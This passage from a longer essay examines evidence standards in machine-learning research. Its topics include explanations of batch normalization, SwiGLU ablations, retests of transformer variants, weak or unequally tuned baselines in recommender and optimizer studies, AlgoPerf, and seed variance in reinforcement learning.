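Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that batch normalization smooths the loss landscape, in which position represents the weights and height represents the loss. The slope at one point is then a better guide to the slope a little further on, so training can safely take larger steps. They found that early in training the gradient changed less along its own direction in batch-normalized networks, by a factor approaching 100. They also proved, for a single layer and under certain conditions, that batch normalization limits how steeply the loss can change. Other ways of normalizing smoothed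 the landscape and sped up training to a similar degree, even though they left the distributions less stable than in a plain network.

The evidence that smoothness explains batch normalization's benefit is weaker than the evidence that reducing covariate shift does not. Santurkar and colleagues reintroduced the shift, and the benefit remained. They did not run the equivalent test for smoothness by making the landscape rough again, while keeping batch normalization, to see whether the benefit disappeared. Smoothness may cause the benefit, or it may accompany some other cause.

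### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received the NIPS conference's test-of-time award for an older paper. Rahimi, then at Google, said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had "become alchemy", and Yann LeCun of Facebook objected (Synced, 2017). Santurkar and colleagues cite the speech when discussing how little anyone understood batch normalization, and they thank Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft.

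Rahimi complained that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked but that nobody understood. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) points out that alchemists also made many practical discoveries, and likens alchemy to cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. Rahimi worried about the alchemists' other beliefs, such as that they could turn base metals into gold. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that society had come to depend on.

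LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. LeCun agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory behind them. The telescope came before optical theory, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. In LeCun's view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only after it has proved useful. LeCun also thought the attitude behind the comparison was dangerous. Machine-learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because nobody could prove that training would converge. LeCun likened keeping to methods with a theory when others work better to looking for lost keys under the street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

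Batch normalization gives each side some support. It sped up training for years without a sound explanation, and a rule against methods that nobody understands would have kept it out of use. But researchers also repeated a doubtful explanation, internal covariate shift, for about three years, and a false explanation can mislead people trying to improve the method. *Normalization Propagation*, for example, proposed a technique to address internal covariate shift.

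The two positions are also closer than the words "alchemy" and "insulting" suggest. At a later conference, Rahimi and several colleagues recommended removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time and running basic sanity tests on its results. Neither kind of experiment requires a theory. The noise experiment didn't require one either, and someone could have run it in 2015.

LeCun's historical argument relies on inventions that lasted, such as the telescope and the steam engine, so it cannot show what proportion of unexplained tricks will work outside the laboratory that found them. Estimating that proportion requires retesting many tricks side by side, including forgotten ones, as researchers have done with changes to the transformer.

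### Gains credited to "divine benevolence"

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. It alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The original feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, replaces every negative result with zero (a function called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

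Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first multiplication and the ReLU with a gated linear unit, which multiplies the input by two matrices, W and V, and uses one result to scale the other. In the variant called SwiGLU, the layer computes

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and ⊗ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry. If an entry of xW is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76, and the matching entry of xV passes through 1.76 times as large. If the entry of xW is −3, the factor is only −0.14, so the gate is nearly closed.

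A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of the original layer's two, and the extra weights alone could improve the score. Shazeer therefore cut the gated layer's inner width from 3,072 to 2,048. With inputs of 768 numbers, both versions have about 4.7 million weights per layer (2 × 768 × 3,072 = 3 × 768 × 2,048).

Shazeer compared seven alternatives with the ReLU baseline on a task of filling in missing text, measured by log-perplexity (lower is better). All five gated variants did better than all three ungated ones. If the eight designs were equally good, this would happen by chance only once in 56 times. The boost from picking the best of seven noisy results is also too small to explain the gains. In shorter runs with several seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.01, so if none of the seven variants were really better than ReLU, the best would still appear to gain about 0.014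 on average. SwiGLU gained 0.053 in those runs.

The results on language-understanding tests were noisier, and Shazeer reported the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) for each task, which biases the scores upward somewhat. SwiGLU still raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a group of such tests, from 72.8 to 74.6, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs.

Shazeer offers no explanation for these gains and ends the paper by saying "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." By Lipton and Steinhardt's standard, this is better than what Ioffe and Szegedy did, because later authors can't cite a joke as established fact, and readers can accept the measured gains without also having to accept an explanation for them.

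### What an ablation can settle

Two of Shazeer's variants work as ablations of SwiGLU. One removes the gate, and the other, called bilinear, removes the Swish function, so the layer multiplies xW by xV. Narang, Chung and colleagues later trained the same four designs in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Loss levels differ between the two papers, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

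| Feed-forward layer | Final loss, Shazeer | Final loss, Narang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| Gate, no Swish (bilinear) | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.789 |

Swish without the gate does slightly worse than the baseline. The gate without Swish gives about 70% of SwiGLU's gain in Shazeer's results and about 80% in those of Narang and colleagues. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the gate, which multiplies two results together, more than from the shape of the Swish curve.

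Ablations are harder to interpret when the parts depend on each other, because there is no correct way to divide the credit between two changes that work only together. Batch normalization by itself cut Inception's training steps by a factor of 2.3, and seven further adjustments, including a fivefold increase in learning rate, cut them by another factor of six. When Ioffe and Szegedy gave the original Inception the same increase in learning rate without batch normalization, its weights grew until the computer could no longer represent them. The apparent importance of batch normalization therefore depends on how it is tested. Adding it to the old network gives a 2.3-fold speed-up, but removing it from the new one would probably make it look indispensable.

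An ablation also cannot decide between the two explanations of batch normalization, since both predict that training slows down without it. Santurkar and colleagues learned more by leaving batch normalization in place and disturbing only what it was supposed to control. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. Ablation can also take too much computing time, and they suggest checking robustness and studying a system's errors closely as other approaches.

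Why gating helps was still an open question in 2026, when Lyu, Xu and colleagues proposed an answer in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They analysed two-layer networks and showed that gating lowers a quantity called the condition number, κ, which limits the speed of training in the approximation they used. After t steps, the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it is guaranteed to have halved after 69 steps when κ is 100, and after seven when κ is 10.

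They then tested whether gated networks only fit their training data faster or also do better on new data at the same training loss. In experiments with image and language models, they found only faster fitting. Their proof assumes random inputs and a ReLU gate, which is very different from SwiGLU in a large language model. Their explanation is a reasonable candidate for the one Shazeer declined to give, and it has more evidence than internal covariate shift had in 2015.

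### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

Researchers had published many changes to the transformer in three years, but the most widely used models included few of them. To find out why, Narang and colleagues rebuilt many of the changes in a single codebase and trained each resulting model in the same way on the same data, keeping either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly equal to the baseline's where possible. They then tested every model on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

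Their results table compares 51 variants with the baseline. Only 15 finished with a lower loss, and several of those gains were tiny. Across short runs, the baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005, and only eight variants beat its final loss by more than 0.02. Five of the eight were gated units, including SwiGLU. The other three were mixture of experts, Switch Transformer and product key memory, which have two to five times as many weights as the baseline but use only some of them at each step. Smaller gains came from RMS norm, which is a simpler form of normalization, and from a modestly deeper network.

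This does not mean that 36 published claims were false, since some variants were never meant to lower the loss. Sharing one set of weights across all layers, for instance, shrank the model from 223 million weights to 65 million, which may justify a somewhat higher loss. Other rows are different settings of one idea. A change can also help in the setup where it was first tested and fail in another, which is the explanation Narang and colleagues prefer. They noticed that the successful changes were mostly minor, or required substantially more weights or time, or had originated in the codebase they were using.

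That last pattern makes the retest weaker as independent evidence for SwiGLU. Shazeer, a co-author of the paper, had developed the gated units with the same code, model and data. For SwiGLU, the experiment was therefore closer to a rerun, though it added translation and other new tasks.

The main objection is that Narang and colleagues did not retune the hyperparameters for each variant. They reply that a useful change should not depend on delicate settings, and that if settings were the problem, the ones they used should still have suited at least a few variants by chance. The second argument is not very strong, because the settings came from an earlier model almost identical to the baseline and so probably suited the baseline better than they suited unusual variants. Such unequal tuning can produce a false ranking. Narang and colleagues themselves had to switch to a different training algorithm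 for two variants, Rezero and Fixup, because both did so badly with the standard one.

They also tested the objection on one case, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on the first result. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline's 2.182 after the same number of steps. That improvement of 0.135 is more than twice what SwiGLU gained over the baseline at that stage. If a few other variants had as much to gain from tuning, more of them would have beaten the baseline.

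Errors in the rebuilt code could also have caused failures. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 changes, most of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion weights. (They count 20 because they include the baseline, which now uses SwiGLU.) With so many comparisons, the usual 5% threshold would probably produce a false win, so they used a stricter one. Only two changes passed, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three seeds.

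Their results with larger models are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. They successfully trained models with seven promising changes at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline's average score on 12 benchmarks, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. At the smaller size, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points. However, all seven comparisons rely on one baseline run, so if that run was unlucky, every change would look better than it is. A strict threshold also misses small real gains, so a change that did not pass may still work.

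### SwiGLU in the open models of 2026

Most leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, still use SwiGLU or something close to it. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, lists the switch from older activation functions to SwiGLU among the few changes to the basic design since 2019. Lyu and colleagues also describe SwiGLU as the default. Companies would benefit from finding something better, so its wide adoption is good evidence that it works well. It is weaker evidence that SwiGLU is the best choice, because developers often copy a successful design without retesting every part. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, an ungated function that squares the output of ReLU scored 0.5 points above SwiGLU at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger, although the 0.5-point difference did not pass their strict threshold.

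Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses a function called SiTU instead of SwiGLU, according to LMSYS (2026), whose engineers adapted their software to run the model. According to arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, SiTU is still gated and behaves like SwiGLU for moderate positive values, but limits very large ones that could make the model unstable. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in November. The main change that Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* is in the attention layers, so K3.1 Pro probably keeps the same gated unit.

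Kimi K3 also uses attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, this was one of the worst changes, and it lowered the score by 6.1 points at the smaller model size and 6.7 at the larger. They used their own implementation and a fixed training recipe, and they acknowledge that the technique may help only in much larger models. Moonshot's engineers could tune the rest of the model around it. A retest with fixed settings is a good way to find changes that help almost anywhere, such as gating, but it can miss a change that works well under the right conditions.

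## New recommenders and optimizers against well-tuned old ones

Narang and colleagues gave nearly all their transformer variants the same settings, which may have put the unusual ones at a disadvantage. Researchers who introduce their own method often give it an advantage instead. They try many configurations of the new method, but run the baseline with its default settings or copy its score from an older paper.

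### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Suppose an old method and a new one respond to the learning rate in the same way, and both reach their best accuracy, 82.0%, at a rate of 0.008. Doubling or halving that rate once lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, doing so twice lowers it by 2 points, and three times by 4.5. The inventors of the new method try five rates.

| Learning rate | New method | Old method |
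|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77.5 | 77.5 (published) |
| 0.002 | 80.0 | not run |
| 0.004 | 81.5 | not run |
| 0.008 | 82.0 (published) | not run |
| 0.016 | 81.5 | not run |

The researchers use a learning rate of 0.001 for the old method because the paper that introduced it used that value, though on a different dataset. They report a gain of 4.5 points, all of which comes from the learning rate.

A gain from a lucky seed tends to disappear when someone repeats the experiment. This gain would persist, because 0.008 is a better rate than 0.001. Ten more seeds, a fresh test set and a significance test would all confirm the gain. Only running the old method at other rates would show that the gain comes from the rate.

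Tuning the baseline a little reduces the new method's unfair advantage but does not always remove it. Suppose the configurations of both methods have scores spread evenly between 70 and 80, and researchers pick configurations at random. The best of n then falls short of 80 by 10/(n + 1) points on average, which is 5 points for one configuration, 1.7 for five and 0.2 for 50. If researchers tried 50 configurations of the new method, it would beat an equally good baseline by an average of 4.8 points if they tried one configuration of the baseline, and by 1.5 if they tried five.

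### Neural recommenders

A recommender system uses records of people's past choices to predict which films, products or articles someone will choose next. One simple technique, nearest neighbours, recommends what users with similar histories chose, or items that attract the same users as the person's past choices. In the late 2010s researchers published many neural networks for the task and reported that the networks did better than simpler techniques.

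Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 of these methods from four conference series between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, even after asking the original authors for missing code and data. They ran those seven with the settings reported as best in the original papers, and used an automated search to try 35 configurations of each simple baseline.

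Six of the seven often lost to at least one simple method. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but it did not consistently beat SLIM, a linear model from 2011, once Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had tuned SLIM too. The table gives one result for each method. On every measure, a higher score is better and means that the system ranked items the user chose nearer the top of its list.

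| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural score | Best tuned older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, hit rate in top 5 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100k, precision in top 10 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.077 | 0.184 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.054 | 0.214 |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in top 10 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 0.184 | 0.291 |
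| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 0.263 | 0.255 |

Some of these defeats are narrow, and beating several baselines at once is hard. A new method that is exactly as good as five rivals will fail to come first five times in six. It is therefore fair to conclude only that CMN and NeuMF had no demonstrated advantage, not that they were worse. CVAE and CDL lost by too much for the number of baselines to explain, although both beat the simple methods on some datasets when the list had 100 or more items.

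The original papers contain several forms of unequal tuning. The CMN paper does not report how it tuned its baselines. The MCRec paper took the settings of two baselines from earlier papers instead of tuning them for the new data. The NeuMF paper tuned a nearest-neighbour baseline only by changing the number of neighbours. NeuMF then became a popular baseline, so later researchers could claim progress by beating a method that had not clearly improved on the older ones.

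Some of the papers had faults besides tuning. The published code for MCRec and NeuMF used test-set results to determine when to stop training. SpectralCF had a huge lead on the data split its authors shared, but that split did not look random. On new random splits, it did no better than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods it reproduced.

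The problem continued after these results were published. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined 13 newer methods that try to infer what a user is currently looking for. The researchers could run the code of five, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. For each of the five, at least one tuned traditional model performed better. The DGCF paper copied "optimal" settings for three baselines from an earlier paper by the same team, which had fixed one central setting, the number of values that represent each user or item, at 64 without tuning it. The KGIN paper gave every model the same 64 values "for a fair comparison", which Shehzad and colleagues call methodologically wrong because the best number differs between models.

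Poor settings hurt DGCF too. With the settings supplied in its authors' code, it found 13.3% of the held-back items in one dataset, compared with the 17.9% reported in the paper. Settings from another team's systematic search raised this to 17.3%. A tuned graph-based method from before neural methods became popular found 18.3%.

Recommender researchers now regularly publish retests, and their main conference, RecSys, has had a track for them since 2020. According to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of such papers, they have improved documentation but rely on a limited set of datasets and algorithms. They often add new models or measures instead of strictly repeating the original experiment. The retests are good evidence about the methods they cover, but those methods are not a random sample of the field.

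### Other fields, and the winner's curse

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined papers that often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods over ten years old. Some of these papers had given the new method a stronger underlying network than the old method. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network throughout and gave every method 50 rounds of automated tuning, the improvements were marginal at best.

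In physics, researchers train networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical solvers. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed this work in *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations* (2024). Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. A solver can be made more accurate by using a finer grid, but it then takes longer. A network that gives rough answers will therefore look very fast beside a solver set to give precise ones. A fair comparison uses an efficient solver and compares the two at the same accuracy or with the same running time. Critics have also objected to unequal tuning in comparisons involving min-p, a rule for choosing a language model's next word.

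*Winner's Curse?* (2018), by Sculley and colleagues including Ali Rahimi, who gave the alchemy speech, offered an explanation. It argued that methods were advancing faster than standards of evidence because papers are more likely to be accepted if their methods beat earlier ones, which leads researchers to run experiments to win rather than to understand something. The title refers to auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, selection and extra tuning tend to exaggerate the lead of the method at the top of a results table.

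Weak baselines can arise without cheating, because tuning the new method makes publication more likely and tuning the baseline makes it less likely. Sculley and colleagues therefore asked researchers to tune the key hyperparameters of every model, including baselines, and to publish the tuning results. They supported their argument with selected examples, so it explains how weak baselines could become common but does not measure how common they are. The review of fluid equations measures this for one field.

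### Optimizers against a tuned AdamW

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. For years the standard choice for language models has been AdamW. For each weight w, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, and takes the step

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v gives every weight a step suited to its own typical gradient. The last term, called weight decay, pulls weights towards zero with a strength λ.

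Many researchers have announced faster optimizers. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of them with AdamW. They found that several earlier papers had taken the settings for their AdamW baseline from the recipe for GPT-3, a much older language model. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speed-up as large as the one claimed for many of the new optimizers.

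To tune all eleven optimizers equally, Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of training text. Using the same settings for every optimizer would have been unfair, because even similar optimizers can need different ones. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

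Speed-up here means the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed, so a speed-up of 1.4 saves 29% of the text.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up after equal tuning, models up to 520 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 1.4 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average |
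| Sophia | 2 | not significant |

SOAP's claim was the closest to the retested figure, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately. This is consistent with weak baselines having inflated the other claims. But Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate. Wen and colleagues trace that discrepancy to code that did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual.

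The fastest optimizers all treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of as separate numbers. In Muon, the averaged gradient M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists its strength in each of several independent directions. Muon steps along an approximation of UVᵀ, so if the gradient has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, it moves about equally far in both.

These gains were real but shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was 66.98, against 67.15 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

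### Muon in 2026

Developers of much larger models have nevertheless adopted Muon. The PyTorch project, which maintains a widely used machine-learning library, lists Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, and GLM-5, with 744 billion, as examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's engineers used Muon for most parts of the model and kept AdamW for the rest. Muon is also now the usual starting point in a public contest, described by Prime Intellect, where entrants may change only the optimizer and its settings.

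The predicted decline may itself have come from unequal tuning, this time to Muon's disadvantage. Wen and colleagues could not run a full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion weights, so they predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search for AdamW but reported no check for Muon. They also adjusted Muon's learning rate for model size but not its weight decay.

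Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived rules for changing both settings as the network gets wider. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Without the rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. The researchers confirmed that doubling or halving the chosen settings for the larger models gave no improvement with AdamW or the other optimizers.

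Small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% difference in computation (2% divided by 0.05). A slightly wrong weight decay can therefore cancel a 1.4-fold speed-up.

Several of the researchers who had reported the decline later reached a similar diagnosis. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link the decline to the usual practice of keeping weight decay constant. They propose replacing weight decay with a rule that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of its updates. They report that this change speeds up Muon by a further 20% to 30% in models of up to 1.2 billion weights.

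At NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. In a model with 30 billion weights, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW with the same batch size. The Muon-trained model scored 2.9 points higher on mathematics and about the same on coding. The team converted the learning rates from one optimizer to the other by matching the size of the updates, rather than tuning them separately. Qiu and colleagues consider that rule wrong for Muon, so any resulting bias probably favoured AdamW. In a 72-billion-weight model, Muon again had the lower loss, and it scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 points lower on mathematics. That comparison is less controlled, because the Muon run also used larger batches and built up to them gradually.

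All these speed-ups are measured in training text or basic computation, which leaves out the extra time Muon needs for each step. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) measured that time in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, using small models on a single processor. They tested 23 configurations each of Muon and AdamW, then trained the chosen ones with five seeds on two language tasks and two image tasks. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language by 3% to 7%, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. Large laboratories can reduce that share to under 10% with better software, so the result matters more for small projects than for the developers of Kimi K2.

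The evidence now favours Muon over a well-tuned AdamW for large language models, with a speed-up closer to 1.4x than 2x. How much of that speed-up remains in the largest models is uncertain, because nobody has published a comparison at that size that tunes both optimizers equally.

### AlgoPerf: fixing the tuning rules in advance

Dahl and colleagues introduced AlgoPerf in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) because the field had no convincing way to compare optimizers. Entrants compete to train several networks to a target score as quickly as possible on identical hardware. The rules set the tuning budget before anyone enters.

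*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first contest, which had two divisions. In one, entrants specified a single range of settings for all tasks, and the organisers drew five configurations from it and counted the fastest. They repeated this five times with new seeds and took the median, so one lucky run could not decide the result. In the other, entrants could leave no settings for the organisers to choose, and any tuning the algorithm did counted as training time. Entrants knew the main tasks and could practise on them, so the organisers also ran altered versions that entrants had not seen. An algorithm that failed on an altered task lost its score on the original.

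Ten teams submitted 18 algorithms to AlgoPerf. A version of Shampoo won the first division and was on average about 28% faster than the organisers' tuned baseline, a close relative of AdamW. This is particularly strong evidence for matrix-based optimizers such as Shampoo, because AlgoPerf measures actual training time and the entrants could not weaken the baseline. In the second division, only the winner, Schedule Free AdamW, beat the baseline, by about 8%. No algorithm in either division reached the target on every task.

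Scoring the entries under such strict rules took 4,270 training runs and about 49,000 hours on machines with eight processors each. Few teams could do that much computing for a single paper, but they could still follow a less demanding rule and fix the number of configurations for each method before starting.

### When easier tuning is a real advantage

A defender of a new method could reply that comparing the best scores after tuning both methods exhaustively doesn't show how easy each is to tune. If the new method works well at almost any setting, while the old one needs 50 attempts to match it, their best scores would tie, but most users would be better off with the new one.

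This is a good argument, but comparing a tuned method with an untuned one doesn't support it. In the invented example, the old method would also have reached 82.0% if the researchers had tried the same five rates on it, so the new one was no easier to tune. To show that a new method is easier to tune, researchers have to give both methods the same budgets and report each one's best score after one configuration, five, ten and so on. The easier method's score will rise sooner, even if both methods end with the same score.

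Akhtar and colleagues tested 23 configurations of each optimizer. They repeatedly drew a few at random and calculated how much worse the best one drawn was than the best of all 23, measured by average loss over training.

| Configurations available | AdamW's shortfall | Muon's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

With equal data and full tuning, Muon beat AdamW by 3% to 4% on the language tasks. If these average shortfalls apply there, AdamW would lead by 1% or 2% for someone who can try only one configuration, and Muon would lead by 2% or 3% for someone who can try five.

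Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, call Muon the easiest to tune of the optimizers they tested. The two findings can both be true because the shortfall depends on which configurations are in the pool. A wide range of learning rates includes more poor ones than a range centred on a value already known to work. AdamW's users also benefit from years of shared experience about sensible ranges, which is not a property of the algorithm. Researchers therefore need to report the range they searched and how they chose it, as well as the number of trials.

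## Random seeds in reinforcement learning

If the same configuration can score very differently on two runs, a comparison between two methods is unreliable even when both had the same tuning budget. The problem is especially severe in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's actions determine what it experiences next, so a small random difference early in training can grow until the agents in two runs behave completely differently.

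### Two curves from one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used an algorithm called TRPO to teach a simulated robot, HalfCheetah, to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves, which plot reward against training time, differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A team comparing a new method with a baseline could therefore mistake a difference caused by seeds for an improvement.

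There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one split with a large gap between the groups shows that such a gap is possible but not how often it occurs. Still, five runs were a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own. Some researchers also averaged only their best few runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several codebases included a search for the best seed.

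Results also varied with the choice of code. Three public implementations of TRPO with the same network design earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A researcher who happened to use the weakest as a baseline could have reported a ninefold improvement by switching to the strongest.

Results still vary a great deal from run to run. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) ran two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 30% of the PPO runs failed on one task, swinging up a pendulum. At that rate, a team that runs PPO five times has a 17% chance of seeing no failures and a 16% chance of seeing at least three.

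Error bars can hide failed runs. Many papers show the standard error, σ/√n, which measures how precisely n runs estimate the average. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, even if 30% of runs keep failing. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer to report the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. In their supervised learning experiments, this spread never exceeded 5%. They also found that layer normalization, a relative of batch normalization, narrowed the spread for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC.

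### Counting the uncertainty on Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent the equivalent of two or three hours of play to learn each of 26 old video games. Researchers scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They have usually compared algorithms by median score across the games, based on three to ten runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games. They repeatedly drew a few of those runs at random to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published score than DER, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that reliable medians would take 50 to 100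 runs. When they artificially raised one algorithm's scores, detecting the difference with medians took 25 runs for a 25% rise and 100 runs for a 10% rise.

Another ranking, CURL's apparent win over DER, depended on the scoring rule. CURL's reported scores used a rule similar to taking the best score reached during training instead of the final one. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL. Such a rule introduces a selection effect within each run, so more seeds would not have removed it.

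Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose an agent plays eight games once each and scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 9.1. The mean is 1.5, mostly because of one game. The median is 0.35, and the interquartile mean is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.45. If the top score falls from 9.1 to 5.1, the mean drops to 1.0 and the interquartile mean stays the same. If the 0.2 becomes 0 instead, the median stays the same but the interquartile mean drops to (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.425. Because the interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median does, it needs fewer runs.

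The interquartile mean is not a good measure of reliability, though, because it drops the lowest quarter of scores along with the highest. If 30% of the runs on each task failed, most of the failures would be dropped, and the rest would make up only 10% of the remaining scores.

Agarwal and colleagues compared pairs of algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 games, and estimated how likely an algorithm was to beat the one it was said to improve on in a random run of a random game. The probability was only 40% to 50% for one pair and 50% to 70% for several others.

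### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, developed a similar probability into a test. They began by measuring where the variation comes from, using five supervised tasks with images, text and proteins. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each:

- the examples that end up in the training and test data
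- the random changes made to training examples, such as flipping an image (data augmentation)
- the starting weights
- dropout
- the order in which the network sees the examples

They also measured the numerical noise that remains when every seed is fixed, and repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of several search methods. The choice of data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of examples or the hyperparameter search. Researchers who vary only the starting weights therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

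In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) considers it risky to compare methods by varying only the seed, or to fix one seed so that others can replicate the result. Bethard found that more than half of 85 language-processing papers used seeds in at least one risky way, and recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. That is reasonable for getting one good network, as long as every method gets the same number of tries.

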